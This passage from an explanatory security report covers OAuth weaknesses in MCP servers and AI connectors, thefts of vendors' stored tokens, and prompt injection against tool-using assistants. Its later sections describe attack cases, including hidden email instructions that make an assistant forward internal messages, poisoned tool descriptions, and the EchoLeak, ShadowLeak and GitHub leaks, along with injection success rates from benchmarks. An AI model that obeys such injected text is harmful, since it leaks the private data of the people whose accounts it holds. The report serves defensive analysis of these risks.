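| Proper comparison of the return address with the registered one | 28 |
| Confirmation that a client identifier belongs to a registered client | 12 |
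| PKCE towards the service behind the MCP server, where the MCP server's own clients must use it | 12 |
| Protection against changes to a return address carried inside the request to that service | 7 |
| Cancellation of a code after its first use | 6 |
| An unpredictable `state` value | 3 |

These rows add up to 335, ten more than the study's stated total. The discrepancy is small and doesn't affect the ranking.

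The finding that all 119 servers were flawed may not generalize, because they are about 5 per cent of the OAuth servers found and not a random sample. Zhou and colleagues chose servers with open registration, and the most common flaw is a form of open registration, so servers that register clients by hand could not have had it. The selection also excluded servers behind corporate access controls, which were probably among the better defended.

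It is debatable whether the top row describes a flaw. Dynamic registration exists to admit clients that nobody has vetted, and a cloud-hosted assistant can legitimately have a return address on any domain. A developer who followed MCP's March 2025 advice could easily end up with a server in that row. Still, seven of the nine entries that the study added to CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, concern this issue. To exploit it, an attacker must persuade someone to approve the connection. The return address on the consent page is that person's best chance of noticing the attack, but 72 of the servers didn't show it there.

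Even without counting registration flaws, 102 of the 119 servers failed on PKCE or the consent page. The 81 PKCE failures are the firmest result, since OAuth 2.1 requires PKCE and accepting requests without it serves no design goal. But even on PKCE, MCP servers may not be unusually bad. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier survey, OAuch, in which 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed, and 43 per cent of those that supported PKCE could be made to skip it. Finding at least one flaw on every MCP server is therefore close to what one would expect from OAuth deployments in general.

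Of the 119 servers, 81 held a further authorization with a service behind them. Two of the flaws can occur only in this double arrangement, and they were rarer than the registration flaws. Twelve of the 81 required PKCE from the AI tool but left it out of their own requests to the other service. Forty servers put the AI tool's return address in the `state` value they sent onward, and seven of these accepted an altered address when the value came back. In one case, involving a server for managing databases, this was enough to take over an account. Servers can fix this flaw by keeping the return address in their own records and sending only a random reference to it.

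Zhou and colleagues recommend that authorization servers reject any request without a PKCE challenge, restrict the return addresses that new clients can register, and always show the address to the user. They would also like servers to move to Client ID Metadata Documents. MCP's July revision took a step in that direction by deprecating dynamic registration, but the survey predates the revision, and no comparable count of servers has appeared since.

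### One platform, many authorization servers

Authorization servers need checking as well as the AI tool, because a tool with dozens of connectors may deal with some that are hostile. Workflow platforms had this problem before MCP existed. *Universal Cross-app Attacks* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security, August 2025) studied 18 platforms that link users' accounts at many services, including Microsoft Power Automate, Amazon Alexa and Google Home.

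In conventional OAuth, a well-known company runs the authorization server, and outside developers register clients with it. On these platforms, the well-known company runs the client instead, and any developer can add an app to the marketplace with its own authorization server. The returned code doesn't identify the app it came from, so the platform has to work that out. Some platforms relied on the `state` value, which shows where the user started, and others on the redirect URI, which is supposed to show where the reply came from. A malicious app could make the two point to different apps, and the platforms did not check that they matched.

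The consequences depended on which clue the platform trusted. On 11 platforms, a malicious app could obtain a code meant for another app and use it to access the victim's account there. On another five, an attacker could connect their own account to the victim's workflow, so that whatever the victim saved went to the attacker. On nine of these 16 platforms, one click on a link could be enough for the attack to work. Luo and colleagues found the problems with a semi-automated tool that examines and alters a platform's network traffic from outside, and reported them to the companies.

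Their fix is to give every app its own redirect URI and to check, before exchanging an authorization code, that the URI and the `state` value belong to the same app. Platforms whose apps already had separate URIs only had to change their own code. Platforms that used one URI for all apps took longer, because each app's developer had to approve the new URI, and disabling the old one immediately would have broken any app whose developer hadn't yet done so.

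MCP's July 2026 revision addresses the same confusion differently. An authorization server should include its own name in the reply, and the client must compare that name with the one it recorded at the start and discard the code if they differ. But authorization servers don't have to send the name yet, and if one neither sends it nor advertises that it will, the client proceeds without the check. MCP's maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a later revision, but until then the protection will be incomplete.

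AI vendors have since repeated the older platforms' mistakes. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the (In)Security of OAuth-based Account Linking in Connector Ecosystems*, found 40 vendors that did not check that the same person started and completed an authorization. An attacker could start linking an account and get a victim to finish, which connected the victim's files or mail to the attacker's assistant. PKCE does not prevent this because it shows only that the same client made the authorization and token requests. Eight of these vendors run OAuth for other companies' AI agents, where a malicious customer could also access accounts belonging to another customer's users.

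The remedy is to finish the link inside the application where the user has signed in, and check there that it is the same user. Amazon did this for Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running AI agents, and also gave each connector a unique return address. The draft update to the IETF's OAuth security advice by Würtele, Luo and colleagues covers both attacks.

### When the server doesn't know who is calling

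The MCP server can use the wrong token even when both tokens are genuine. Suppose the vendor's server obtains the manager's tracker token and then uses it for every request, whoever sends it. Huang, Dai and colleagues call this caller identity confusion in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026). They describe servers for Slack and Amazon's cloud that sign in once at startup with powerful credentials. Anyone who can reach such a server can then use the owner's access, for example to read or post messages, without stealing a token.

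Huang and colleagues searched the source code of 6,137 MCP servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript for missing checks on the current caller. Their checker traces the code from the point where a tool request starts to run to any sensitive step, such as running a command or calling an outside service, and looks for such a check along the way. Where the code leaves this unclear, the checker runs the server and tries the tool. In validation, it detected about nine in ten of the authorization cases, with a false positive rate of 4 to 5 per cent.

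It flagged 2,846 servers, or 46.4 per cent. In the detailed counts, which overlap, 1,279 servers had no check at all, 242 checked once and reused the result for everyone, and 1,639 made some check while running but relied on what was already in memory or covered only part of what the server could do.

The number of these that are dangerous in practice is much less certain. The study counted projects, not running installations, and some of them are programs that an AI application starts on the user's own computer. Under MCP's rules, such servers should not use the OAuth process, and a stranger can't call one unless somebody exposes it to a network. Popular projects give a better idea of the serious cases. Among 87 MCP-related projects with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, Huang and colleagues found eight with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands remotely.

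They attribute the problem to server developers rather than to MCP itself, which lets each developer decide how to store and reuse an authorization. The current rules make a safe server easier to build. A client must send its token with every web request, and the July revision removed the sessions that a server might have used to remember a caller. If a server keeps data between requests, such as a half-finished ticket, MCP's guidance is to store it under the user named in the verified token and refuse it to anyone else. A server can store the tracker tokens the same way, so that a request with the manager's MCP token uses only the manager's tracker token.

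## What happens when an AI vendor's stored tokens are stolen

A server that matches each request to the right user still has to store those users' tokens. Between August 2025 and June 2026, thieves used tokens issued to four vendors to access data belonging to the vendors' customers. Context.ai and Drift sold AI products. Gainsight and Klue sold ordinary business software that connected to customers' accounts through OAuth.

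### One store, many customers

The support assistant runs overnight, so its vendor has to keep refresh tokens on its servers. If 500 companies use the assistant and each connects a mailbox, a tracker and a chat service, the vendor holds 1,500 refresh tokens. To get the same access without breaching the vendor, a thief would have to breach all 500 companies.

A thief can also use a stolen token without passing a password or second-factor check, because the authorization server made those checks before it showed the consent screen. Renewing a token doesn't involve the user, so the server can't ask for a code then either. A confidential client must present its own secret or key to renew a token, but a thief inside the vendor's systems may find that credential stored near the tokens.

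A stolen OAuth token often keeps working after the user changes their password. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) lists this as one reason thieves value these tokens, along with the broad scopes many apps hold and how rarely organisations review an app once someone has approved it. Microsoft, which tracked thefts from Salesforce customers between mid-2025 and mid-2026, found that the thieves' bulk queries often looked like an integration's normal activity. Because nobody had signed in, the queries set off none of the usual alerts about odd sign-ins.

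### Context.ai and Vercel

In June 2025 Context.ai released AI Office Suite, a product whose AI agents prepared documents, spreadsheets and presentations and could act in the user's other applications. Of the products in the four thefts, it is the most similar to the support assistant. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, was not a customer. But at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work Google account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026). Context.ai adds that Vercel's own settings appear to have allowed this.

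In March 2026 Context.ai found an intruder in the servers it rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, warned one customer, and shut down both the AWS environment and the product. It did not conclude until April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken OAuth tokens belonging to some of its users and had apparently used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. Shutting down the servers could not disable a stolen Google token, because Google decides whether the token still works.

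According to Vercel's security bulletin (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Workspace account and used it to get into the same person's Vercel account. From there the attacker moved into Vercel's internal systems and read customers' environment variables, the settings an application loads when it starts, which often include database passwords and keys for other services. Customers could mark a variable as sensitive so that no one could read it back, and the attacker decrypted variables without that mark. Trend Micro reports that the mark was off by default and that a typical project has 10 to 30 variables. One employee's consent therefore put at risk the passwords of companies that had never dealt with Context.ai.

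Neither company has explained how a token led to the takeover of an account. A stolen token doesn't sign anyone in by itself, but the attacker may have used it to find a password in a message or a file, or to read a reset link. Or Vercel may mean by "take over" only that the attacker used the token to read what was in the account. It is just as unclear how the attacker got from the Workspace account into Vercel's systems. Trend Micro suggests company-wide sign-in, credentials found in mail or files, or another connected tool. A narrower grant might have stopped the attack at that point if the attacker depended on what the token could read, but it would have helped much less if the attacker already had the employee's password from somewhere else.

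The account of how the intruder first got into Context.ai comes from Hudson Rock, a company that sells data about infected computers. Its *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* traces the intrusion to February 2026, when an employee looking for Roblox cheats infected their computer with Lumma. Lumma is an infostealer, malware that copies saved passwords and browser sessions. The stolen data included Google Workspace credentials and logins for several developer services. Hudson Rock calls the link "highly probable" because this was the only infection at Context.ai in its database and came a month before the intrusion. The timing makes this a reasonable inference, but neither Vercel's nor Context.ai's bulletin mentions an infostealer. Trend Micro lists the infection as confirmed, but one of the reports it relies on, CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with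 malware disguised as Roblox cheats*, attributes the finding to Hudson Rock and so adds no independent evidence.

CyberScoop also noted that each company blamed the other. Both were partly right, since the attack depended on the vendor losing its tokens and the employer letting staff grant such broad access.

Vercel published its bulletin on 19 April and closed the incident on 16 October. It said the incident affected a "limited subset" of customers, plus a small number of accounts found later, but has given no figure. At least one key may have leaked before the bulletin. The evidence for this is a single post, cited by Trend Micro, in which a Vercel customer said that OpenAI had warned on 10 April about a leaked key the customer had stored only at Vercel.

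### Salesloft Drift

Drift, an AI chatbot for sales teams, belongs to the software company Salesloft. It usually connects to Salesforce to track a company's dealings with its customers. According to The Record's *Salesloft*, investigators from Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, found that an intruder had access to a Salesloft GitHub account from March to June 2025. The intruder downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up automated jobs. The intruder also reached Drift's AWS environment and stole the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services.

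*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the exports, which ran from 8 August until at least 18 August. The thief first counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a customer's Salesforce system, then downloaded records in bulk; one query was for up to 10,000 cases. The thief then searched the stolen data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Larsen and colleagues believe these credentials were the main goal. The thief deleted the query jobs to hide the activity, but Salesforce's logs survived.

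On 9 August the thief also used tokens from a separate integration, Drift Email, to read mail in what Larsen and colleagues call a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The theft exposed only accounts that someone had connected to Drift. If the integration had used domain-wide delegation, which lets one client act as any user in an organisation, the same theft could have exposed every mailbox in the organisation.

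Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's active tokens on 20 August. Salesloft was still telling customers who didn't use Salesforce that they were unaffected. Investigators confirmed the mailbox thefts on 28 August, and Google then revoked the Drift Email tokens and disabled the integration. A vendor connected to ten services may need ten separate revocations, because each authorization server controls only the tokens it issued.

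Larsen told The Record that Google knew of at least 700 victims. They included the security vendors Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks. Most of the data stolen from these and other victims came from support tickets.

### Gainsight and Klue

Gainsight makes software for managing customer relationships. On 19 November 2025, Salesforce told Gainsight about requests that used Gainsight's tokens but did not come from its servers. The next day, someone claiming to be the thief emailed Mandiant a file of 285 tokens. Gainsight's *How We Accelerated a Year of Security Work in Weeks* says that the oldest dated from October 2017 and the newest from August 2023. The thief had tested about 250 of them on 22 October and used the working ones from 16 November until Salesforce cancelled them all on 19 November.

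Nobody knows where the tokens leaked from. Gainsight's logs go back only one year, and Mandiant found no trace of the theft in them, so the company assumed the worst, that its own systems were the source. By late November only about 23 per cent of the 285 tokens were still in those systems, because customers had replaced the rest over the years.

The number of victims is also uncertain. SiliconANGLE's *Gainsight breach compromises major tech firms’ Salesforce instances* (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce systems. According to *Gainsight expands impacted customer list following Salesforce security alert*, Gainsight's chief executive, Chuck Ganapathi, said at the time that the company knew of "only a handful" of customers whose data was affected. The higher figure includes every system the thief could have entered, not just known losses. The reported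 dates differ too. The *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which supervises US brokerage firms, says Salesforce confirmed unauthorised access from 23 October, more than three weeks before the use that Gainsight describes.

The theft of OAuth tokens from Klue, which collects information about its customers' competitors, took hours. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) reports that the intruder got in on 11 June 2026 with a credential that Klue had created for a prototype integration and then abandoned. The credential had stayed active for four years, according to TNW's *Klue says the hackers who stole its customer data are deleting it*. The intruder used it to change the code on Klue's servers, adding code that collected customers' tokens. Klue held tokens for at least nine platforms, including Google Drive, SharePoint and Slack.

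The data known to have been stolen came mainly from Salesforce. Obsidian Security's *Technical Analysis of the Klue Attack* examined four affected organisations. One lost about 13.9 million records. From another, the thieves exported more than 100 types of record overnight, over roughly 12 hours. Klue noticed the intruder on 12 June and began revoking tokens, but the thieves already had the data. Staff at Huntress, a security company, received extortion emails on 16 June. Huntress (2026) later confirmed that the files the thieves published about it held only Salesforce data.

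FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* on Klue listed more than a dozen organisations that had confirmed an impact, including the password manager LastPass. SecurityWeek's *More Klue Breach Victims Identified as Hackers Get Hacked* later put the number at roughly two dozen. The count includes only organisations that came forward themselves, so it is more reliable than Google's figures for Drift and Gainsight but probably too low.

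### Stolen sign-ins to AI accounts

A thief can reach connected mail without holding an OAuth token by stealing the user's session with the AI tool. When someone signs in, the site gives their browser a session cookie that keeps them signed in. Infostealer malware can copy that cookie, and the thief can load it into another browser to use the account without entering a password or second factor. If the user has connected a mailbox, the thief can ask the assistant to search it. The vendor's server then sends the user's OAuth token to the mail service, which accepts it because it is valid.

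In August 2026 Anthropic emailed users of its Claude assistant whose sessions had been stolen this way. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) quotes the notice, in which Anthropic attributes the thefts to general-purpose malware that usually arrives with an unofficial download. The malware listed includes Lumma, the program in Hudson Rock's account of Context.ai. Anthropic signed the affected users out, removed their saved payment methods and refunded unauthorised charges. It also warned them to remove the malware before changing any passwords, because a program still running on the computer could steal the new session too.

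The thief aimed to use up the victims' paid usage, according to the notice quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Warning*. Zorz reports no theft of connected mail or files. Such theft is a risk because of how the accounts work, but there is no documented case of it in this campaign.

Stolen sessions are easy to find. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* analysed a batch of infostealer data, covering 5,871 infected machines, that criminals gave away on Telegram on 2 August 2026. Okta found 561 Anthropic session tokens on 404 of the machines (about 7 per cent), and 164 of those tokens had not reached their expiry date. Some of the 164 may still have been useless, since a provider can cancel a session early.

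Okta's broader conclusion that most of the machines held AI-related sessions needs some caution because it depends on counting Google sessions, which were present on 4,144 machines. Those sessions count as AI-related because Google uses one sign-in for all its services, but a thief who has one may be able to open the victim's Gmail directly and has little need of an AI assistant.

### Tokens that work for one sender

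In all four OAuth thefts, the thieves needed only a copy of a token to use it. Two standards can prevent this by tying a token to a private key that the client never sends.

With mutual TLS, the client proves its identity when it opens the encrypted connection. On an ordinary web connection only the server presents a certificate. Here the client presents one too, and proves that it holds the matching private key. The authorization server stores a hash of the client's certificate with the token:

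`x5t#S256 = BASE64URL(SHA-256(certificate))`

The resource server computes the same hash from the certificate on the connection it receives, and refuses the token if the two differ.

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) does a similar job inside each web request, which makes it easier to use in phone and desktop apps and on networks where another machine handles the encryption:

1. The client generates a private key and a matching public key.
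2. When it requests a token, it sends a short signed statement that contains the public key. The authorization server ties the token to a hash of that key.
3. For each call, the client signs a fresh statement with the type of request, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token.
4. The resource server checks the signature, confirms that the key matches the token, and rejects a statement that is too old or was made for another address.

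A thief who has only the token can't sign the statement. But a vendor can adopt either method only if the mail service or the tracker issues and checks such tokens. The benefit also depends on where the vendor keeps its key. An intruder takes both the key and the tokens if they sit on the same server. But if separate hardware signs requests and never releases the key, the intruder can use the tokens only while still inside the vendor's systems.

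Neither method helps when someone grants access to the thief's own app, because that app would have its own valid key. Microsoft describes callers who posed as IT support and talked employees into approving a malicious app disguised as Data Loader, a Salesforce tool.

### Shorter lives and separate storage

A short-lived access token offers little protection if the thief also has the refresh token, so the refresh token's lifetime matters more. Nudge Security's *Klue breach exposes Salesforce data across the SaaS supply chain* (2026) notes that the Klue thief used refresh tokens to maintain access to some customers' systems.

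Rotation, in which every renewal replaces the refresh token, would have made most of the Gainsight file useless. A token from 2017 would have stopped working the next time the connector renewed it. Gainsight has since introduced single-use refresh tokens, renewal every few hours, and limits on the addresses its tokens work from. It also lists PKCE as an improvement, but PKCE protects the code in the first exchange and would not have protected tokens that already existed.

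When a token has just been stolen, rotation mainly helps detect the theft, and only while the genuine client also keeps renewing. Context.ai's client stopped renewing when the company shut the product down, so rotation would not have detected a thief who kept renewing after that. A vendor that closes a product needs to revoke its customers' tokens before it turns off the servers.

A token vault is a separate service that stores the refresh tokens. It gives the vendor's other software a short-lived access token when needed or, in a stricter design, makes the API call itself and returns only the result. An intruder who controls the vendor's application can still send requests through a strict vault but can't steal the tokens. If Klue had used one, the exports would have had to pass through Klue's own systems and would have ended when staff removed the planted code. Outsourcing the connections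 may not be enough to protect the tokens. Context.ai says a third-party service handled its agents' actions in other applications, yet the intruder probably still obtained tokens.

None of the companies has published a test of these measures against its own case. The entries below are inferences from the published accounts.

| Theft | Token tied to a key stored elsewhere | Rotation of refresh tokens | Strict token vault |
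|---|---|---|---|
| Context.ai | Blocks use of the copied token at Google | Little help after the shutdown | Keeps the token out of the intruder's hands if the vault is outside the breached environment |
| Drift | Blocks the Salesforce exports and the mailbox access | Could cut the ten days of exports short | Same as for Context.ai |
| Gainsight | Blocks reuse of the old tokens | Makes most of them useless years earlier | Unknown, since nobody knows where they leaked |
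| Klue | Blocks direct calls to Salesforce | Too slow, because the thieves exported data within hours | Stops the planted code from collecting tokens |
| Claude sessions | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The last row shows no protection because the thief uses the vendor's genuine client. The matching defence in that case is to tie the session cookie to the user's device. Okta describes such a scheme, Device Bound Session Credentials. Chrome 145 for Windows can support it, but each website must also add support.

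These measures also do not prevent the first break-in. Salesloft would still have had an intruder in its GitHub account, and Klue would still have had a forgotten credential that could be used to change its code.

### An old integration problem

None of the four OAuth thefts depended on a decision by an AI model. The thieves took tokens and wrote their own queries, and the Drift thief would have got the same records even if the chatbot had followed a fixed script. The cases largely support the view that AI vendors have simply joined the many companies that hold credentials for their customers' systems. Gainsight's oldest stolen token predates today's AI assistants by years, and Klue held tokens for nine platforms to research its customers' competitors.

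AI tools are likely to add more OAuth grants, and broader ones. The maker of an assistant meant to handle whatever a user types can't list in advance the permissions it will need, so it has a reason to ask for everything, rather than only the permissions a single-function product would need. Employees can also connect such a tool themselves when their employer isn't a customer, as happened at Vercel.

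One "Allow All" grant doesn't establish a trend, though. Nudge Security, which sells help with this problem, lists AI tools among the products that staff may have connected to Salesforce but gives no count. None of the investigations into these thefts compares how many grants AI tools and other integrations hold, or how broad those grants are. An identity provider could make that comparison from its own records by counting grants per user and scopes per grant for each kind of app.

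The objection applies less well to the stolen Claude sessions. A thief who searches a connected mailbox through the assistant relies on the model to choose which messages to open, and doesn't need to know how to query a mail service. A check on the model's actions could at least inspect that request. It would not have covered the four OAuth thefts, because the thieves called Salesforce and Google directly.

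## How a language model chooses among permitted actions

The support assistant holds tokens for the mailbox, the tracker and the chat channel, and its model chooses how to use them. Anyone can send text to that model by emailing the support team, so an attacker may be able to misuse the assistant's access without stealing a token.

### One run of the assistant

Suppose a customer writes that she can't log in since the last update. The assistant's next run goes roughly like this:

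1. The application around the model assembles its context, which is the text the model receives before it produces its next output. The context holds the manager's standing instructions and a description of each tool.
2. The model outputs a request to read new mail. The connector makes that call with the mail token, and the application adds the customer's message to the context.
3. The model proposes a ticket by writing a short structured text, such as `create_ticket(project="SUPPORT", title="Login fails after update")`.
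4. The application checks that the call has the right form and passes it to the connector, which attaches the tracker token and sends the request.
5. The tracker confirms that the token is valid and that its permissions cover new tickets. It then creates the ticket.
6. The application adds the ticket number to the context, and the model proposes the chat post in the same way.

The model never handles an OAuth token here. It proposes a call, and ordinary software carries it out. Surapani and colleagues argue that authorization belongs just before the call is executed, because the roles in a request are now split among different parties. The manager set the task, the model chose the action, the connector holds the credential and the tracker receives the request.

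The request to the tracker contains a token, a project and a title, but not the manager's instructions or the customer's email. It would be identical whether the assistant opened the ticket because the customer reported a fault, because the model misread a thank-you note, or because a stranger told it to by email.

Better logs at the tracker wouldn't fix this, because the tracker never receives the reason for a call. The application could attach an explanation to each call, but the same model that chose the call would write the explanation. Surapani and colleagues say a correct decision depends on what authority is available and on whether the content that prompted the call was entitled to prompt it. The tracker can check only the authority. The application has both the email and the proposed call, but even it can't simply look up which sentence led to the call, because the model's output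 depends on everything in the context.

### Instructions from whoever wrote the mail

Prompt injection exploits that gap. The independent researcher Simon Willison coined the term in 2022, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on tests the company ran before releasing the model, gives a typical case. An attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. The user asks the assistant to summarise the inbox, and if the attack works, the assistant forwards the messages as if the user had requested it. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without knowing anything about their owners.

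This is a confused deputy problem, because the model can use the manager's authority to follow a stranger's instruction. It is harder to fix than Hardy's case, where the compiler received the user's file name and its own installation rights through separate channels, so a programmer could have kept them apart. In a model's context, the manager's instructions and the stranger's email are both text. Applications label which is which, and developers train models to respect the labels, but this training produces only a tendency, and nothing else enforces the distinction.

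An assistant that had to ignore every request in an email couldn't do its job, because customers write to request things. The manager wants it to follow "Please log this as a bug" but not "please include your last ten tickets in the reply", though both come from strangers. To tell such requests apart, the model has to judge what the manager would want, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

Malicious instructions can reach the model through tool descriptions as well as email. Under MCP, the model chooses tools by reading descriptions that each server's developer wrote, and Shen and colleagues point out that the protocol doesn't validate this free text. A dishonest developer can put instructions in a tool's description, and the model may follow them while choosing a tool, before it has read any email. The developer can also provide a harmless description during a review and change it afterwards.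 So a currency converter that the manager added once and rarely uses can affect how the model uses the tracker.

### What a leak requires

For an injected instruction to leak data, three conditions have to hold at once:

- the tool can read private data;
- the model reads text that an outsider can influence;
- the tool has some way to send data to where the outsider can get it.

In 2025, Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an assistant that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker can exploit this combination to leak the private data. Removing any one of the three stops the leak, but not other harm. For example, an assistant with no way to send anything out can still close the wrong tickets because of instructions in an email.

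An assistant that reads mail meets the first two conditions, because the mailbox holds private data and accepts messages from outsiders. The narrow grants described earlier limit the third, a way to send data out, by letting the assistant write only to the tracker and one chat channel, which outsiders normally can't read. This is safer than a grant that includes sending mail, but data can still leak, because many chat services automatically fetch a preview of any link someone posts. If the model has written a customer's details into the link's address, the fetch sends them to whoever runs the site.

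Three findings from 2025 show how the conditions meet in connected accounts.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a user's mail, files and chats. The security company Aim Security found that an attacker could exploit it by sending the victim an email with hidden instructions. When the victim later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved that email along with internal documents, using the victim's own permission to read across Microsoft 365. The instructions made the model put internal data into the address of an image in its answer, and the victim's browser sent the data out when it loaded the image. The victim didn't have to open the email or click anything, and Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites the case as a leak with no user interaction. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers,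 so customers didn't have to install anything.

In the ShadowLeak attack, the security company Radware hid instructions in an email and then had ChatGPT's Deep Research agent go through the Gmail inbox, which the user had given it permission to read. The agent collected personal details from other messages and leaked them by using its ordinary browsing tool to open a web address that contained them. Because the browsing happened on OpenAI's servers, an employer monitoring its own network would not have seen the leak. OpenAI fixed the problem before Radware published it in September.

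Both attacks needed only permission to read, with no scope for sending mail or posting messages. The earlier table of paths counted the systems a tool can write to, so it missed other ways for data to leave, such as through an image or a web address.

The third is the GitHub case, where text in a public repository led a developer's assistant to reveal data from private ones. Shen and colleagues describe it as an attack by outsiders, but it appears to come from a demonstration that Invariant Labs published in May 2025, using repositories the company had set up itself. The developer's token gave the assistant access to both the public and private repositories, and the assistant published the private data in a proposed change to the public one. GitHub's server did what the token allowed, so its code had no bug to patch. Invariant Labs recommended limiting an assistant to one repository per session,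 so that an assistant working in a public repository cannot reach private data.

Researchers found all three, so they establish that these routes worked and say little about how often criminals use them.

Limiting which addresses a tool can contact does not always stop it from leaking private data. According to VentureBeat, the security company PromptArmor ran a test in early 2026 on Claude Cowork, which could contact only approved addresses. One of those addresses belonged to Anthropic's own API, and an injected instruction made Cowork send private data out through it.

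### How often injection succeeds

AgentDojo, published in 2024 by researchers at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs, was the first widely used test for agents with tools. It gives a model 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel accounts, and plants instructions in the data the tools return, for a total of 629 attack cases. Fewer than a quarter of the attacks succeeded against the best agents of the time. AgentDojo is now mainly useful as a base for other tests, such as the one by Sharma and colleagues. Newer models do so well on fixed sets of known attacks that the scores barely distinguish them, and a model that scores well on old attacks can still be vulnerable to a new one.

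The Fable 5.1 card, from September 2026, reports several kinds of test. One is a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. Gray Swan built it with the British and American governments' AI institutes. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen from public competitions because they worked on several models. The other tests are each harder in some way. In the coding and screen-control tests, a program called Shade learns to write attacks by practising on the same scenarios later used to score it. The browser test uses attacks that first worked on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

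Anthropic tested two safeguards. Probes inspect a tool's output before the model acts on it. Auto mode adds a second check, which can block a dangerous call before it runs.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Up to 15 | 1.0% | Not reported |
| Coding, first Shade attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% | 2.05% (probes) |
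| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% | 12.80% (probes) |
| Controlling a computer's screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% (probes) |
| Browsing | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% | 0% (auto mode) |

The "up to 15" figure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, while the Shade and browser rows give the share of all attempts that succeed. The benchmark's tool-use scenarios are the closest to the support assistant's job, and the rate in those was 0.0 per cent even after 15 attempts. On the same benchmark, attacks on the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2 per cent of the time. For most of the other models, the rate was between 24 and 53 per cent. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the other companies' public services may include extra safeguards.

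The stronger attacker's 56.87 per cent comes entirely from attacks that went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possible hacking, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Fable 5.1 may be very hard to inject, or the filter may have diverted the texts that looked most like attacks and left it with the easier ones. The published figures can't rule out the second explanation. Customers get Fable 5.1 together with the filter and the fallback model, so the figures in the table are the relevant ones for deciding what to connect.

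The Claude Opus 5 results show most clearly how much the success rate depends on the attacker. In July, Anthropic reported that Shade succeeded in 0.56 per cent of coding attempts against the model. In September the figure was 2.68 per cent, after Gray Swan corrected a settings error and the tests began to include fallbacks. The stronger Shade attacker succeeded in 90.93 per cent on the same 40 scenarios.

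Anthropic calls these tests deliberately permissive because a real attacker doesn't know the target's setup and risks detection with every attempt. That is fair for a tool a company built for itself, but an attacker can open an account with a commercial workflow tool, connect a spare mailbox and practise in private. The only thing they wouldn't know then is the manager's particular instructions.

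Other published results are consistent with this, though not directly comparable. According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol withstood 97.13 per cent of indirect injections, which arrive in material the model reads, and 99.99 per cent of direct ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long business tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells security services and so has an interest in that finding, but its tasks resemble the support assistant's work more closely than a coding scenario does.

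### What a small rate adds up to

If each hostile message has a chance *p* of succeeding, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* messages succeeds is:

`1 - (1 - p)^n`

Here *n* counts hostile messages, not the assistant's 40 emails a day, most of which are harmless.

| Chance per hostile message | 10 messages | 100 messages | 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
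| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 3% | 26.3% | 95.2% | Over 99.9% |

The middle row uses the success rate for a single attempt against Fable 5.1 on the Gray Swan benchmark. At that rate, one hostile email a day has a 31 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in a year. The bottom row is close to the 3.1 per cent that Anthropic's July card reports for a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol.

The evidence contradicts the assumption that attempts are independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within a hundred. The formula predicts 38 per cent for ten attempts and 99 per cent for a hundred. It overshoots because some situations are much harder to attack than others, so an attacker who has failed nine times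 is probably facing one of the hard ones.

An attack's success rate per attempt can also understate the risk, because attackers can learn from each failure and reuse a text that works. Suppose a vendor's assistant serves 500 companies and an attacker sends each of them the same email. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, the expected number of successes is half a company, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But the 500 assistants run the same model with similar instructions, so they will tend to respond to the email in the same way. The attack will then usually fail everywhere but occasionally succeed against a great many companies at once, which is worse for the vendor than the average suggests.

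### Errors without an attacker

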